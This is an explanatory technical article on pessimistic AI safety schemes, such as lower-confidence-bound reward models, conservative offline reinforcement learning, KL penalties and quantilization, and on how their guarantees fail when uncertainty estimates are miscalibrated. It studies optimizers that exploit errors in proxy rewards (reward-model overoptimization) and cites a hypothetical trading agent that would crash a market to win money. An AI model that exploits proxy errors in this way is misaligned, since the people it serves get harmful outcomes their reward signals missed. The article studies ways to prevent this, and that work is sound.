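# How safety schemes built on pessimism depend on the quality of uncertainty estimates

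## Pessimistic safety schemes and the uncertainty estimates they use

In decision theory and machine learning, pessimism means choosing actions by a deliberately low estimate of their value, and lowering that estimate further when the decision-maker is less certain. For example, a doctor who has seen one drug work in a thousand patients may reasonably prefer it to another that did slightly better in only three. In several proposals for safe AI, the system similarly avoids actions whose results it can't predict well, which makes it possible to prove a limit on how badly it can do.

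Every such guarantee requires some measure of uncertainty to track the real errors in the system's estimates. For simple models, statisticians can prove that this condition holds. For large neural networks, the measure comes from approximations, and the system applies it to situations unlike those in its data. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimates. This problem recurs across schemes that look quite different.

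### Why maximising an estimate favours its errors

Systems that learn from data seldom have direct access to the true reward, the quantity people care about. They instead optimise a proxy reward, a learned score that is too high for some actions and too low for others. Even random errors do not cancel out when the system picks the action with the highest score, because a high score is evidence both that the action is good and that its score is an overestimate.

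Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, works through their simplest case. Three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate is right on average, with an error of standard deviation σ. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85σ, so a decision-maker who picks that option expects 0.85σ on average and gets zero. With ten options, the expected disappointment rises to 1.54σ. It shrinks when the true values are far apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. It also shrinks when the estimates share their errors, because a shared error shifts them all by the same amount. In general, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's,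 which averages zero.

In the three-option case, the curse inflates the estimated value of the chosen option but doesn't lead to a worse choice, because all the options are equally good. When some estimates are more uncertain than others, the choice can be worse too. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) considers a learner that has tried some actions more often than others and estimates each action's reward by averaging the rewards it observed. If single rewards have a standard deviation of one, the average of N trials has a standard error of 1/√N, so the standard error for an action tried once is ten times that for an action tried a hundred times. A mediocre action with one lucky trial can then look better than a good action tried many times. Jin and colleagues attribute this to a spurious correlation, which arises because the choice and the errors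 both depend on the same data.

Overestimates also do more damage than underestimates. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, bound the loss from maximising an estimate in place of the truth by a sum of two terms:

loss ≤ min over x of [shortfall of x + underestimate of x] + max over x of [overestimate of x]

The shortfall of x is the gap between its true value and the best available value. The minimum is small if one good option has a reasonably accurate estimate. The maximum is small only if no option has a large overestimate, which is much harder to achieve. Buckman and colleagues argue that practical problems tend to come close to this worst case. Bad options vastly outnumber good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them, so the option with the largest overestimate is probably a bad one.

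Smith and Winkler's own remedy was Bayesian. The decision-maker combines each estimate with prior beliefs about plausible values, and ranks the options by the result. With the right prior the average disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim's objection is that somebody has to supply the probability distributions, and it is unclear where they would come from. Pessimistic schemes face the same objection while aiming at something more demanding, which is protection in a bad case rather than accuracy on average. Their shared form is:

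choose x to maximise: estimate(x) − penalty(x), where the penalty grows with uncertainty

The most direct version uses the penalty bσ(x), where σ, the uncertainty estimate, is the model's estimate of how far its prediction may be from the truth, and b, the confidence multiplier, sets how cautious the system is. Subtracting this penalty from the prediction gives a lower confidence bound. The relevant uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data or knowledge and more data could reduce it. For example, enough tosses of an unfamiliar coin reveal its bias, but the next toss of a fair coin remains unpredictable.

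Algorithms that learn by trial and error often add a bonus for uncertainty, instead of subtracting a penalty, so that they explore. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that optimism leads a system away from the situations it has data about, while pessimism keeps it among them. Pessimism reduces overestimates but creates new underestimates, and a system with a very large b will pass over good actions merely because they are unfamiliar.

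### Five schemes

Lower-confidence-bound rewards apply the formula almost literally. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A pessimistic version replaces the score r̂(x) with

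r̂(x) − bσ(x)

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, estimated uncertainty using five reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. The models differed only in their random seeds, which changed the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. One of their objectives was the lowest of the five scores, which protects the system as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. Another was the average score minus a weight times the variance of the scores. Because the variance is σ squared, if the estimated σ is half what it should be, this penalty falls to a quarter of its correct size, while a penalty of bσ would fall to half.

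Offline reinforcement learning deals with decisions that unfold over many steps, where the system has a fixed record of past behaviour and no chance to experiment. Hospital records and driving logs are typical sources. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues works backwards from the last step and gives each action a in each situation s the value

Q(s,a) = estimated reward now + estimated value of what follows − Γ(s,a)

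where Γ is a bound on the error of the estimate. The value of what follows already contains later penalties, so the deductions add up along any path through poorly known territory. For models that are linear in a known list of features, Jin and colleagues write Γ as a multiplier times √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The vector φ describes the action and its situation, and the matrix Λ tallies how much data the record holds in each direction of feature space. This is bσ in other notation. Other methods have no explicit error bar. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used one, adds a term to the training objective that pushes down the values of actions the learner would favour and pushes up the values of actions in the record.

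A KL penalty measures something else, the distance from familiar behaviour. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The trusted policy is behaviour that people believe to be safe, such as that of human demonstrators, and the reference policy π_ref is the one a scheme stays close to, usually a learned approximation of the trusted policy (an approximation with its own errors, which matter for the guarantees). Training then maximises

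r̂(x) − λ log[π(x)/π_ref(x)]

The average of the log ratio over the policy's own actions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The weight λ is called the KL coefficient. An answer that training has made ten times more likely than under the reference policy gets a penalty of about 2.3λ, regardless of how accurate the reward model is on that answer.

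Quantilization puts a hard limit on the same ratio. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, as an alternative to outright maximisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the motivating case of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and then draws at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's behaviour:

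π(x) = π_ref(x)/q for actions in the top fraction q, and 0 for all others

With q = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it is under the reference policy. A disastrous action that the reference policy takes once in a million decisions would be taken at most once in a hundred thousand. Setting q = 1 gives plain imitation of the reference policy. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Taylor's reason for this rule is that quantilizing achieves the highest expected proxy reward possible when no probability ratio may exceed 1/q.

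Safe exploration is for systems that have to learn by trying things, where some trials do harm. A robot that tunes its own controller is an example. The system keeps a confidence band around a safety measure g, running from ĝ(x) − bσ(x) to ĝ(x) + bσ(x), and tries a setting only if

ĝ(x) − bσ(x) ≥ h

where h is the lowest acceptable level of safety. The lower bound acts as a gate here instead of a deduction. Each permitted trial brings new data, the band narrows around it, and neighbouring settings may then pass the gate. Fresh data can correct a poor band, but the system may discover that the band was too narrow only by having an accident.

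Buckman and colleagues show that a penalty for leaving the reference policy is an uncertainty penalty with a trivial measure of uncertainty. They start from a penalty based on real uncertainty, replace the uncertainty about each action with the largest possible error, and simplify. The resulting penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. (Their proof measures this by total variation distance, half the sum of absolute differences in probability, and not by KL divergence.) Such a penalty is safe, but it remains even when unlimited data have shown that a departure is harmless, so the system may never reach the best policy. Buckman and colleagues conclude that a penalty based on real uncertainty is strictly better in theory, but they added in 2020 that the trivial measure was the only one that could be implemented for neural networks with a guarantee. In practice,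 designers have had to choose between this crude measure, which ignores where the errors are, and a finer one that may be wrong about them.

| Scheme | Rule | What serves as uncertainty | Setting for caution | What protection requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-confidence-bound reward | Maximise r̂ − bσ | σ, for example the spread of several reward models | b | True reward no lower than the bound |
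| Offline reinforcement learning | Maximise a value reduced by Γ at each step | Error bound Γ, or a penalty on learned values | Multiplier in Γ, or penalty weight | Γ at least as large as the real error for every situation and action |
| KL penalty | Maximise r̂ − λ log(π/π_ref) | Log probability ratio to the reference policy | λ | Safe reference policy, and a proxy whose errors are not so large that they outweigh the penalty |
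| Quantilization | Sample from the top fraction q of π_ref | Probability ratio, at most 1/q | q | Low expected harm under the reference policy |
| Safe exploration | Try x only if ĝ − bσ ≥ h | Width of the confidence band | b and h | True safety measure inside the band wherever the system might go |

### What it means for an uncertainty estimate to be right

Bayesian statistics defines σ as the width of the posterior distribution for an action's value. A prior distribution gives the plausibility of each possible model of the world before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule uses the data to turn it into a posterior distribution, which gives each model's plausibility afterwards. The more the models that remain plausible disagree about an action's value, the larger σ is. In Jin and colleagues' example of repeated trials, σ is 1/√N if the prior favours no value in particular. For a neural network,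 the exact calculation would have to weigh every possible setting of millions or billions of parameters, which no computer can do, so practitioners use an approximate posterior instead.

There are four common kinds:

- An ensemble is a set of models trained separately from different random starting points, and the spread of their predictions serves as σ. Training and storing several copies is expensive for large language models, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as the reason to look for cheaper estimates.
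- Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass during training. If the switching continues at prediction time, repeated passes give different answers, and their spread serves as σ.
- A Laplace approximation takes the trained network and places a bell-shaped distribution around its parameters, with a width that depends on how sharply the training loss rises when they change. A steep rise means that the data fix a parameter closely, and a flat region means that many values would fit about as well.
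- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often an independent bell curve for each parameter, and searches it for the member closest to the exact posterior. The spread of predictions under that member serves as σ.

All of these depend on which models the learner considers. Realizability is the assumption that the true model is among them. If it fails, even an exact posterior can assign high probability to a wrong answer. Steier (2025) warns in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that a common version of this mistake is to apply guarantees for linear models to whatever features a deep network has learned.

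Researchers test uncertainty estimates mainly by checking calibration, which is how closely claimed probabilities match observed frequencies, on average over a stated distribution of cases. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. For numerical predictions, researchers usually check interval coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the predicted interval. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of cases.

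Data coverage, despite the similar name, describes how well the data, or the reference policy, represent the actions that a policy takes. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a strong version, uniform coverage, in which the data include every action in every situation that can arise, from a weak version, single-policy coverage, in which they need only include what one optimal policy would do. Much of pessimism's appeal is that the weak version can be enough for an offline guarantee. Jiang and Xie measure data coverage by the largest ratio between how often a policy takes an action and how often the action appears in the data. For a single decision, quantilization caps this ratio, with the reference policy in place of the data. An offline learner cannot improve its data coverage, as Steier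 notes, so it has to guard against the gaps.

Poor data coverage is likely to lead to distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on. Some shift has outside causes, such as changes in a hospital's patients over the years. The optimiser causes the shift that matters most here. When it chooses actions that earlier policies rarely took, the model has to make predictions about cases that were rare in its training data.

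The guarantees require a condition stricter than calibration. They apply only if the true value lies within the claimed bounds everywhere the proof needs it to, which is called the validity event. In Jin and colleagues' definition, the error must be no larger than Γ for all situations, actions and steps at once, and this must hold with at least a stated probability, such as 95%, over the random draw of the dataset. By contrast, a model whose 95% intervals miss 5% of the time is perfectly calibrated, regardless of which cases it misses.

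### Two actions and a wrong σ

This example shows how an error in σ can lead to a wrong decision. Let b = 2. Action A has an estimated value of 1.0 and a σ of 0.1, as it would after a hundred trials in Jin and colleagues' setting. Action B has an estimated value of 2.0, and its σ should be 1.0, as after a single trial. The lower confidence bounds are 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 for A and 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 for B, so the system chooses A.

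Now suppose that the approximate posterior gives a standard deviation of 0.3 for B, as if the estimate were based on about eleven trials. B's bound becomes 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, and the system chooses B, although neither the estimates nor the formula has changed. If B's true value is 0.6, the system has given up an action worth about 1.0 for a worse one with a claimed floor of 1.4. A calibrated interval for B, from 0 to 4, would have contained 0.6. The interval used, from 1.4 to 2.6, does not, so the validity event has failed. If B's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.0, an interval of ±0.6 contains the true value only about 45% of the time, rather than the claimed 95%.

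More caution, in the form of a larger b, can correct a scale error, in which σ is wrong by the same factor in every case. But no single b can correct a ranking error, in which σ does not order cases by their real error.

| Reported σ for A and B | b | Bound for A | Bound for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 1.0 (correct) | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | A |
| 0.03 and 0.3 (scale error) | 2 | 0.94 | 1.4 | B |
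| 0.03 and 0.3 (scale error) | 6.67 | 0.8 | 0 | A |
| 0.1 and 0.05 (ranking error) | 2 | 0.8 | 1.9 | B |
| 0.1 and 0.05 (ranking error) | 20 | −1.0 | 1.0 | B |

With the scale error, both values of σ are 30% of what they should be, so dividing b by 0.3 restores the original bounds. An engineer could find the right b from a sample of cases with known outcomes, provided that the same factor applied to later cases. With the ranking error, B appears more certain than A, so raising b lowers A's bound faster than B's and widens B's lead. A penalty that is the same for every action has no effect on the choice, so a pessimistic scheme can change the choice only through differences in σ between actions.

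The original misreport, 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, lies between these cases because it ranks the two uncertainties correctly but gets their ratio wrong. With only two actions, a b above 5 restores the choice of A. This fix can fail when there is a third action, C, with an estimate of 1.2 and a correctly reported σ of 0.15. If all the σ values are correct and b = 2, C has the highest bound, 0.9. If B's σ is misreported as 0.3, C beats B only when b is above 5.3 and beats A only when b is below 4, so no value of b selects C.

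## Theorems for lower confidence bounds in offline learning and reward modelling

To find out how bad a pessimistic system's choices can be, theorists bound its loss, which is the true value of the best available choice minus the true value of the system's choice. The main theorem for offline learning concerns pessimistic value iteration, which is the backward calculation of Jin and colleagues with its error bound Γ. If the validity event holds, then

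loss ≤ 2 × (Γ, averaged over the best policy's path and summed over its steps)

The path is the sequence of situations and actions that a policy leads to. If the validity event has a probability of 95%, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. Only the best policy's path appears on the right-hand side, so the guarantee is no weaker when the data contain almost no information about thousands of bad actions.

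### The one-step proof

For a single decision, the proof takes three lines. Let r(x) be the true value of action x, r̂(x) its estimate, and x* the best action. The system chooses x̂, the action with the highest r̂(x) − Γ(x).

r(x*) − r(x̂)

≤ r(x*) − [r̂(x̂) − Γ(x̂)], because the true value of x̂ is at least its lower bound

≤ r(x*) − [r̂(x*) − Γ(x*)], because no action has a higher lower bound than x̂

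≤ 2Γ(x*), because the true value of x* is at most r̂(x*) + Γ(x*)

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives this derivation in a footnote and describes it as folklore. The same steps work with any other action in place of x*, but the bound then grows by that action's own shortfall. One good action with a small Γ is therefore enough for a useful guarantee.

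The proof uses only the lower bound at x̂ and the upper bound at x*. But neither action is known in advance, and x̂ depends on the errors in the data, so the theorem assumes that the bounds hold for every action.

### When errors exceed the bound

Now suppose that the error at x can exceed Γ(x) by an excess e(x), which is zero wherever the bound holds. The same three steps give

r(x*) − r(x̂)

≤ r(x*) − [r̂(x̂) − Γ(x̂)] + e(x̂)

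≤ r(x*) − [r̂(x*) − Γ(x*)] + e(x̂)

≤ 2Γ(x*) + e(x*) + e(x̂)

The two excesses enter the formula in the same way, but e(x̂) is much more likely to be large. The best action x* does not depend on the data, so e(x*) is the excess at one fixed action. But the system finds x̂ by maximising r̂ − Γ, which equals the true value plus the overestimate minus Γ. Wherever an overestimate exceeds Γ, the excess raises the action's score, so the search favours actions with a large excess. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to the lower bound.

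For example, suppose one option is worth 1 and the system's estimate of it is almost exact. A thousand other options are worth 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The system's σ is correct for every option, and b = 2. For each bad option, the average excess overestimate is below 0.01. But the system picks a bad option whenever any of the thousand errors is above 3, which happens about 74% of the time.

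A larger b solves this problem if σ is correct. Xiao and colleagues use b = √(2 log(k/δ)) for k actions and a failure probability of δ, which is about 4.45 for a thousand actions and δ = 5%. A bad option then needs an error above 5.45 to win, and the chance that any bad option has such an error is about 1 in 40,000. If an approximate posterior gives half the correct σ, the required error falls to about 3.2, and the system picks a bad option about 47% of the time.

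### Decisions over many steps

Jin and colleagues extend the argument to many steps by splitting the loss between two paths. Let ι(s,a) be the amount by which the learned value of action a in situation s falls below the value it should have, given the learner's own estimates for the next step. If the policy always takes the action with the highest learned value, then

loss ≤ (sum of ι along the best policy's path) − (sum of ι along the learned policy's path)

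where both sums are averages over the paths that each policy may take. With a valid Γ, ι lies between 0 and 2Γ. The sum along the learned policy's path can then only reduce the loss, and the guarantee follows.

If errors can exceed Γ by e, then ι lies between −e and 2Γ + e, and the bound becomes

loss ≤ (sum of 2Γ + e along the best policy's path) + (sum of e along the learned policy's path)

The excess now adds up across decisions, so a system that makes 100 of them with an average excess of 0.05 could lose 5 more than the guarantee allows from its own path alone. That path may include situations that are absent from the data, some of them reached through the system's earlier mistakes. The backward calculation makes this worse because an inflated value at a late step raises the learned value of every earlier action that leads towards it.

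### What pessimism gains over other rules

For linear models, Jin and colleagues prove a matching limit on all algorithms, and they conclude that pessimism is minimax optimal, which means that no rule has a substantially better guarantee in the worst case. Xiao and colleagues show that this does not single out pessimism. They study a single choice among k actions, where action i has n_i recorded trials, and consider every rule that picks the highest value of

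average observed reward + a/√n_i

A negative a gives pessimism, a positive a gives optimism, and a = 0 gives the greedy rule, which uses the averages unadjusted. For every a between −b and b, the worst-case loss is of order 1/√n_min, up to a logarithmic factor, where n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried action. No rule can improve on that order, because in the worst case the system lacks data about an action that might be the best, and adjusting the averages cannot supply that data.

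The result holds even if a differs from action to action. In this simple setting, a system whose σ is too small, or whose σ ranks the actions wrongly, keeps the worst-case guarantee as long as no penalty is larger than a valid one would be. It loses the more useful guarantee, which depends on the best action alone. Suppose there are a thousand actions with true values between 0 and 1, and the best has 10,000 trials while another has only one. With δ = 5%, the guarantee that depends on the best action limits the average loss to about 0.14, while the worst-case guarantee depends on the action with one trial and allows any loss up to 1.

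Xiao and colleagues also compare the data each rule needs. Pessimism does well if at least one good action has many trials. Optimism does well if, for some good action, every worse action has many trials, which is a much stricter condition when there are many actions. If five out of ten actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one trial each, pessimism has the better bound in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions, one of them well tried, the guarantee falls to half of cases. In simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism outperformed both other rules approached 100% as the number of actions grew. They also constructed problems with a hundred actions in which optimism performed best, because the data contained few trials of the best actions and many of the others.

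Any rule that does well on one problem does arbitrarily worse than the best achievable result on another. Pessimism differs from optimism and the greedy rule in that its loss stays roughly proportional to the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. The case for pessimism therefore depends on the dataset containing good behaviour, which is a reasonable expectation when the data come from a trusted policy, but much less so when they record mostly bad decisions.

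### Where a valid bound exists

When a system can list every situation and action in a table, it can base Γ on counts, with a bound that shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N trials. For larger problems, Jin and colleagues prove that the linear form from the previous section, b√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), is valid if the rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in d known features. The square root is then the exact posterior standard deviation from a Bayesian linear regression. The multiplier, however, is far larger than the 2 of a textbook interval:

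b = c × d × H × √log(2dHK/δ)

Here H is the number of steps, K is the number of recorded runs, and c is an unspecified constant. Part of the factor d arises because the algorithm reuses the same data at every step, which makes errors at different steps depend on each other. Using separate data for each step reduces the factor to √d.

If the data cover the best policy's path well, the loss is at most of order d^1.5 × H²/√K. With d = 100 features and H = 10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, K has to exceed 100 million before this bound falls below 10, the largest possible loss when each reward is between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore supports the shape of the penalty better than it supports any value of b that an engineer would use.

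Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for kernel models, which can represent a much wider range of functions. The result requires more than realizability, the condition that the model can represent the true values. Jiang and Xie explain that a learner in offline reinforcement learning can meet this condition and still fail to learn the true values, because these algorithms fit the values at each step to targets computed from their own estimates of what follows. The model must also be able to represent the targets that result from wrong estimates, a condition called Bellman completeness.

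Importance sampling can evaluate a policy without any model of values. It reweights each recorded run by how much more likely the run would be under the new policy than under the policy that produced it. But in Jiang and Xie's bound, the number of runs needed grows as C^H, where C is the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities and H is the number of steps in a run. With C = 2 and H = 50, C^H is about 10^15.

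Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that neural networks have no comparable formula for Γ. Their algorithm penalises the spread of an ensemble of value networks, and their convergence theorem assumes that a valid uncertainty measure is available. They write that an ensemble can satisfy this assumption, but report that an ensemble alone does not produce good enough estimates in practice. To improve the estimates, their algorithm keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour early in training and gradually relaxes this constraint. This may well help, but the theorem does not establish that the resulting spread is a valid uncertainty measure.

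Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) get closer to a proof in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They show that in linear problems the spread of an ensemble estimates the same quantity as the linear formula. Their method also trains on artificial data points, which pair recorded situations with actions that the current policy would take. They prove that the penalty is valid in linear problems if each artificial point has the exact target value. Knowing that value would require knowing what happens after an action that may never have been tried, which they acknowledge is impossible in practice, so their algorithm uses its own estimate minus a penalty instead. The theorem's condition is therefore unmet for unfamiliar actions, where pessimism matters most, and the substitute depends on the same estimates whose errors the penalty was meant to cover.

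### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier uncertainty-based methods performed poorly because offline learning demands very accurate uncertainty estimates. Conservative Q-learning avoids an explicit σ. It trains the value function Q to minimise

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × (squared prediction error)

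where α is the penalty weight. With unlimited data and an exact representation of Q, this lowers the learned value of each situation s by α times

D(s) = sum over actions of π(a|s) × [π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1]

plus similar deductions for later situations. Here π is the learned policy and π_β is the behaviour in the record. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies D as the Pearson χ² divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. If the record splits 90–10 between two actions, a policy that splits 80–20 has a D of 0.11, and one that splits 50–50 has a D of 1.78.

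With limited data, sampling error can push the learned values up again, and α has to be large enough to outweigh it. Kumar and colleagues prove that the learned value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α > C × R_max/(1 − γ) × max over s of 1/(√N(s) × D(s))

N(s) is the number of times situation s appears in the data, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The constant C is unknown and depends on δ and on how much the rewards and transitions vary. If C is twice what the designer assumed, α has to be twice as large. The threshold also rises as the policy gets closer to the recorded behaviour, because the penalty shrinks while the sampling error remains. In the two-action example, the 80–20 policy needs 16 times the α of the 50–50 policy.

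In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues tuned α automatically for simulated robots and used fixed values for Atari games, without computing this threshold. On three tasks they compared the learned values with the policy's actual returns. The learned values were lower each time, whereas taking the lowest value from an ensemble tended to overestimate the returns. This is encouraging for those tasks, but it does not show that the same α would be large enough elsewhere.

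The guarantee is also limited to the average over the policy's actions, so the values of individual actions, especially those common in the record, may still be too high. The basic proof assumes that the learner can represent every value exactly. Kumar and colleagues extend the proof to linear models, and to neural networks through the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which treats a very wide network as approximately linear in its parameters.

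Bai and colleagues object that conservative Q-learning penalises all unrecorded actions equally, even those that closely resemble recorded ones. The objection has merit because D, like other penalties for leaving a reference policy, does not depend on where the value estimates are wrong.

### Pessimistic scores for reward models

Training a language model on a reward model's scores is usually a one-step problem, because the model writes an answer and receives one score. For reward models that are linear in known features, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive confidence intervals that allow for differences in annotators' reliability. They apply these intervals to best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Their pessimistic version instead keeps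 the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, and its expected loss shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of human comparisons. The features can come from a language model with its last layer removed, and the theory treats them as fixed. If those features leave out something people care about, the intervals do not account for the resulting error.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a posterior distribution p over the reward r of an answer, and ask which single score should replace it in training with a KL penalty. They imagine an adversary who may replace p with a worse distribution q, but who has to pay λ times the KL divergence between them:

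pessimistic score = min over q of { E_q[r] + λ KL(q‖p) }

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/λ)], and let q* be the distribution p(r) × exp(−r/λ)/Z, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Then

E_q[r] + λ KL(q‖p)

= λ E_q[log(q(r)/p(r)) + r/λ]

= λ E_q[log(q(r)/q*(r))] − λ log Z

= λ KL(q‖q*) − λ log Z

A KL divergence is never negative, and this one is zero when q = q*. The minimum is therefore

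−λ log E_p[exp(−r/λ)]

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E_p[exp(−r/λ)] = exp(−μ/λ + σ²/(2λ²)), and the score becomes

μ − σ²/(2λ)

The pessimism comes entirely from the adversary. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation without an adversary gives μ + σ²/(2λ), which rewards uncertainty.

Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining an ensemble's scores, each of which is a limit or an approximation of the entropic formula. The table applies them to an example with λ = 0.1, in which eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it 0.

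| Rule | Relation to the entropic formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Limit as λ becomes very large | 0.80 |
| Entropic formula | Exact for these ten scores | 0.16 |
| Minimum | Limit as λ approaches zero | 0 |
| Mean minus variance/(2λ) | Exact if p is normal | −0.09 |

The variance rule gives a lower score than any model in the ensemble does, because it treats scores that fall into two clusters as if they were normally distributed.

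The penalty in the normal formula, σ²/(2λ), is very sensitive to errors in σ. With λ = 0.1 and a true σ of 1, the penalty should be 1/0.2 = 5. If the reward model's estimate of σ is 0.5, the penalty is only 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, so the score is 3.75 too high. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(score/λ). Relative to an answer with a correct score, this one is therefore too likely by a factor of exp(3.75/0.1) = exp(37.5), or about 2 × 10^16.

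Even the correct penalty of 5 relies on information that an ensemble can't supply. The adversary's distribution q* is centred ten standard deviations below μ here, so the penalty depends on p having the shape of a normal distribution far beyond any score the ensemble is likely to produce. The minimum of five independent draws from p averages only 1.16 below μ. Applied directly to five scores, the entropic formula gives a value between their minimum and λ log 5 = 0.16 above it. Using either the minimum or the entropic formula would therefore deduct only about 1.0 to 1.2 on average, where the normal formula deducts 5.

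For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues recommend estimating the variance and using the normal formula. But with five members, the relative error on the variance is √(2/4), or about 71%, so a penalty that should be 5 has a standard error of about 3.5. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take 201 members. These figures assume that the members are independent draws from the right posterior. If they all share a mistake, adding members only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong spread.

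The weight 1/(2λ) also depends on using the same λ for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, which Hahami and colleagues did for simplicity. Coste and colleagues treated the weight on the variance as a free setting, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning it may have compensated for miscalibrated variances. Tuning the weight can compensate for a scale error, as tuning b can. When the formula fixes the weight, any error in σ affects the score without this correction.

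## Theorems for quantilizers and KL penalties with a learned reference policy

Quantilizers and KL penalties depend on a reference policy that rarely does harm. They do not need an error bound for each action, which is hard to get from a neural network. The guarantees take only a few lines to prove when the reference policy is the trusted policy itself. If the reference policy is a learned model, the guarantees also depend on the probabilities it assigns to actions that were not in its training data.

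### The quantilizer's bound on harm

A q-quantilizer takes an action x either with probability π_ref(x)/q or not at all. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains.) Let c(x) be the harm from x that the proxy reward leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

expected harm of the quantilizer

= Σ π(x) c(x)

≤ Σ [π_ref(x)/q] c(x)

= (1/q) × expected harm of the reference policy

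This bound comes from Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers. To use it, nobody has to know which actions are harmful.

Taylor also proved that quantilization achieves the highest expected proxy reward among rules that meet this limit for every possible harm function c. If a rule makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, and that action is the only harmful one, expected harm rises by more than a factor of 1/q. Every rule that meets the limit must therefore keep all its probability ratios at or below 1/q. A quantilizer maximizes expected proxy reward under that cap by raising the probabilities of the highest-ranked actions to 1/q times their reference values until the total reaches one.

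*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, applies the same argument to errors in the proxy reward. If the average error under the reference policy is at most c, the quantilizer's average overestimate is at most c/q. A designer who can tolerate an average overestimate of r would set q = c/r, so c = 0.01 and r = 0.2 give q = 0.05. This assumption is much weaker than the validity event because it bounds only the average error over the reference policy's own actions, not the error at every action.

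### Where c and the trusted policy come from

*Embedded Agency* objects that nobody has explained how to find a trusted distribution, estimate c or choose r. A designer could estimate c by sampling from the reference policy and checking the results, but rare disasters can dominate the average without appearing in the sample. Suppose the reference policy causes a loss of 10,000 once in a million decisions, which adds 0.01 to c. A sample of 10,000 decisions has a 99% chance of missing this disaster. If all other errors average 0.001, a designer who misses it will estimate c at 0.001 and, with r = 0.2, choose q = 0.005. The real c is 0.011, so the real limit on the overestimate is 2.2, eleven times what the designer intended.

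*Embedded Agency* adds that designers may be tempted to set q too low. Lowering q seems to improve performance, but the risk also grows until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a forum post, proposes choosing q from a generalization bound, which is a statistical limit on a model's average error on new cases. Such a bound suits quantilization because the new cases can come from the reference policy. But these bounds usually assume that the maximum error is known, and a designer worried about catastrophes may not know it.

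The assumption that harm is never negative also matters. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Suppose half of a company's ordinary decisions have unseen benefits worth 100 and the other half have unseen losses of 100. The reference policy breaks even, but its expected harm, counting only the losses, is 50. With q = 0.1 the bound on harm is 500, which gives no protection because the largest possible loss is 100. If the proxy reward favours the losing decisions, the quantilizer incurs the losses without the benefits that offset them under the reference policy.

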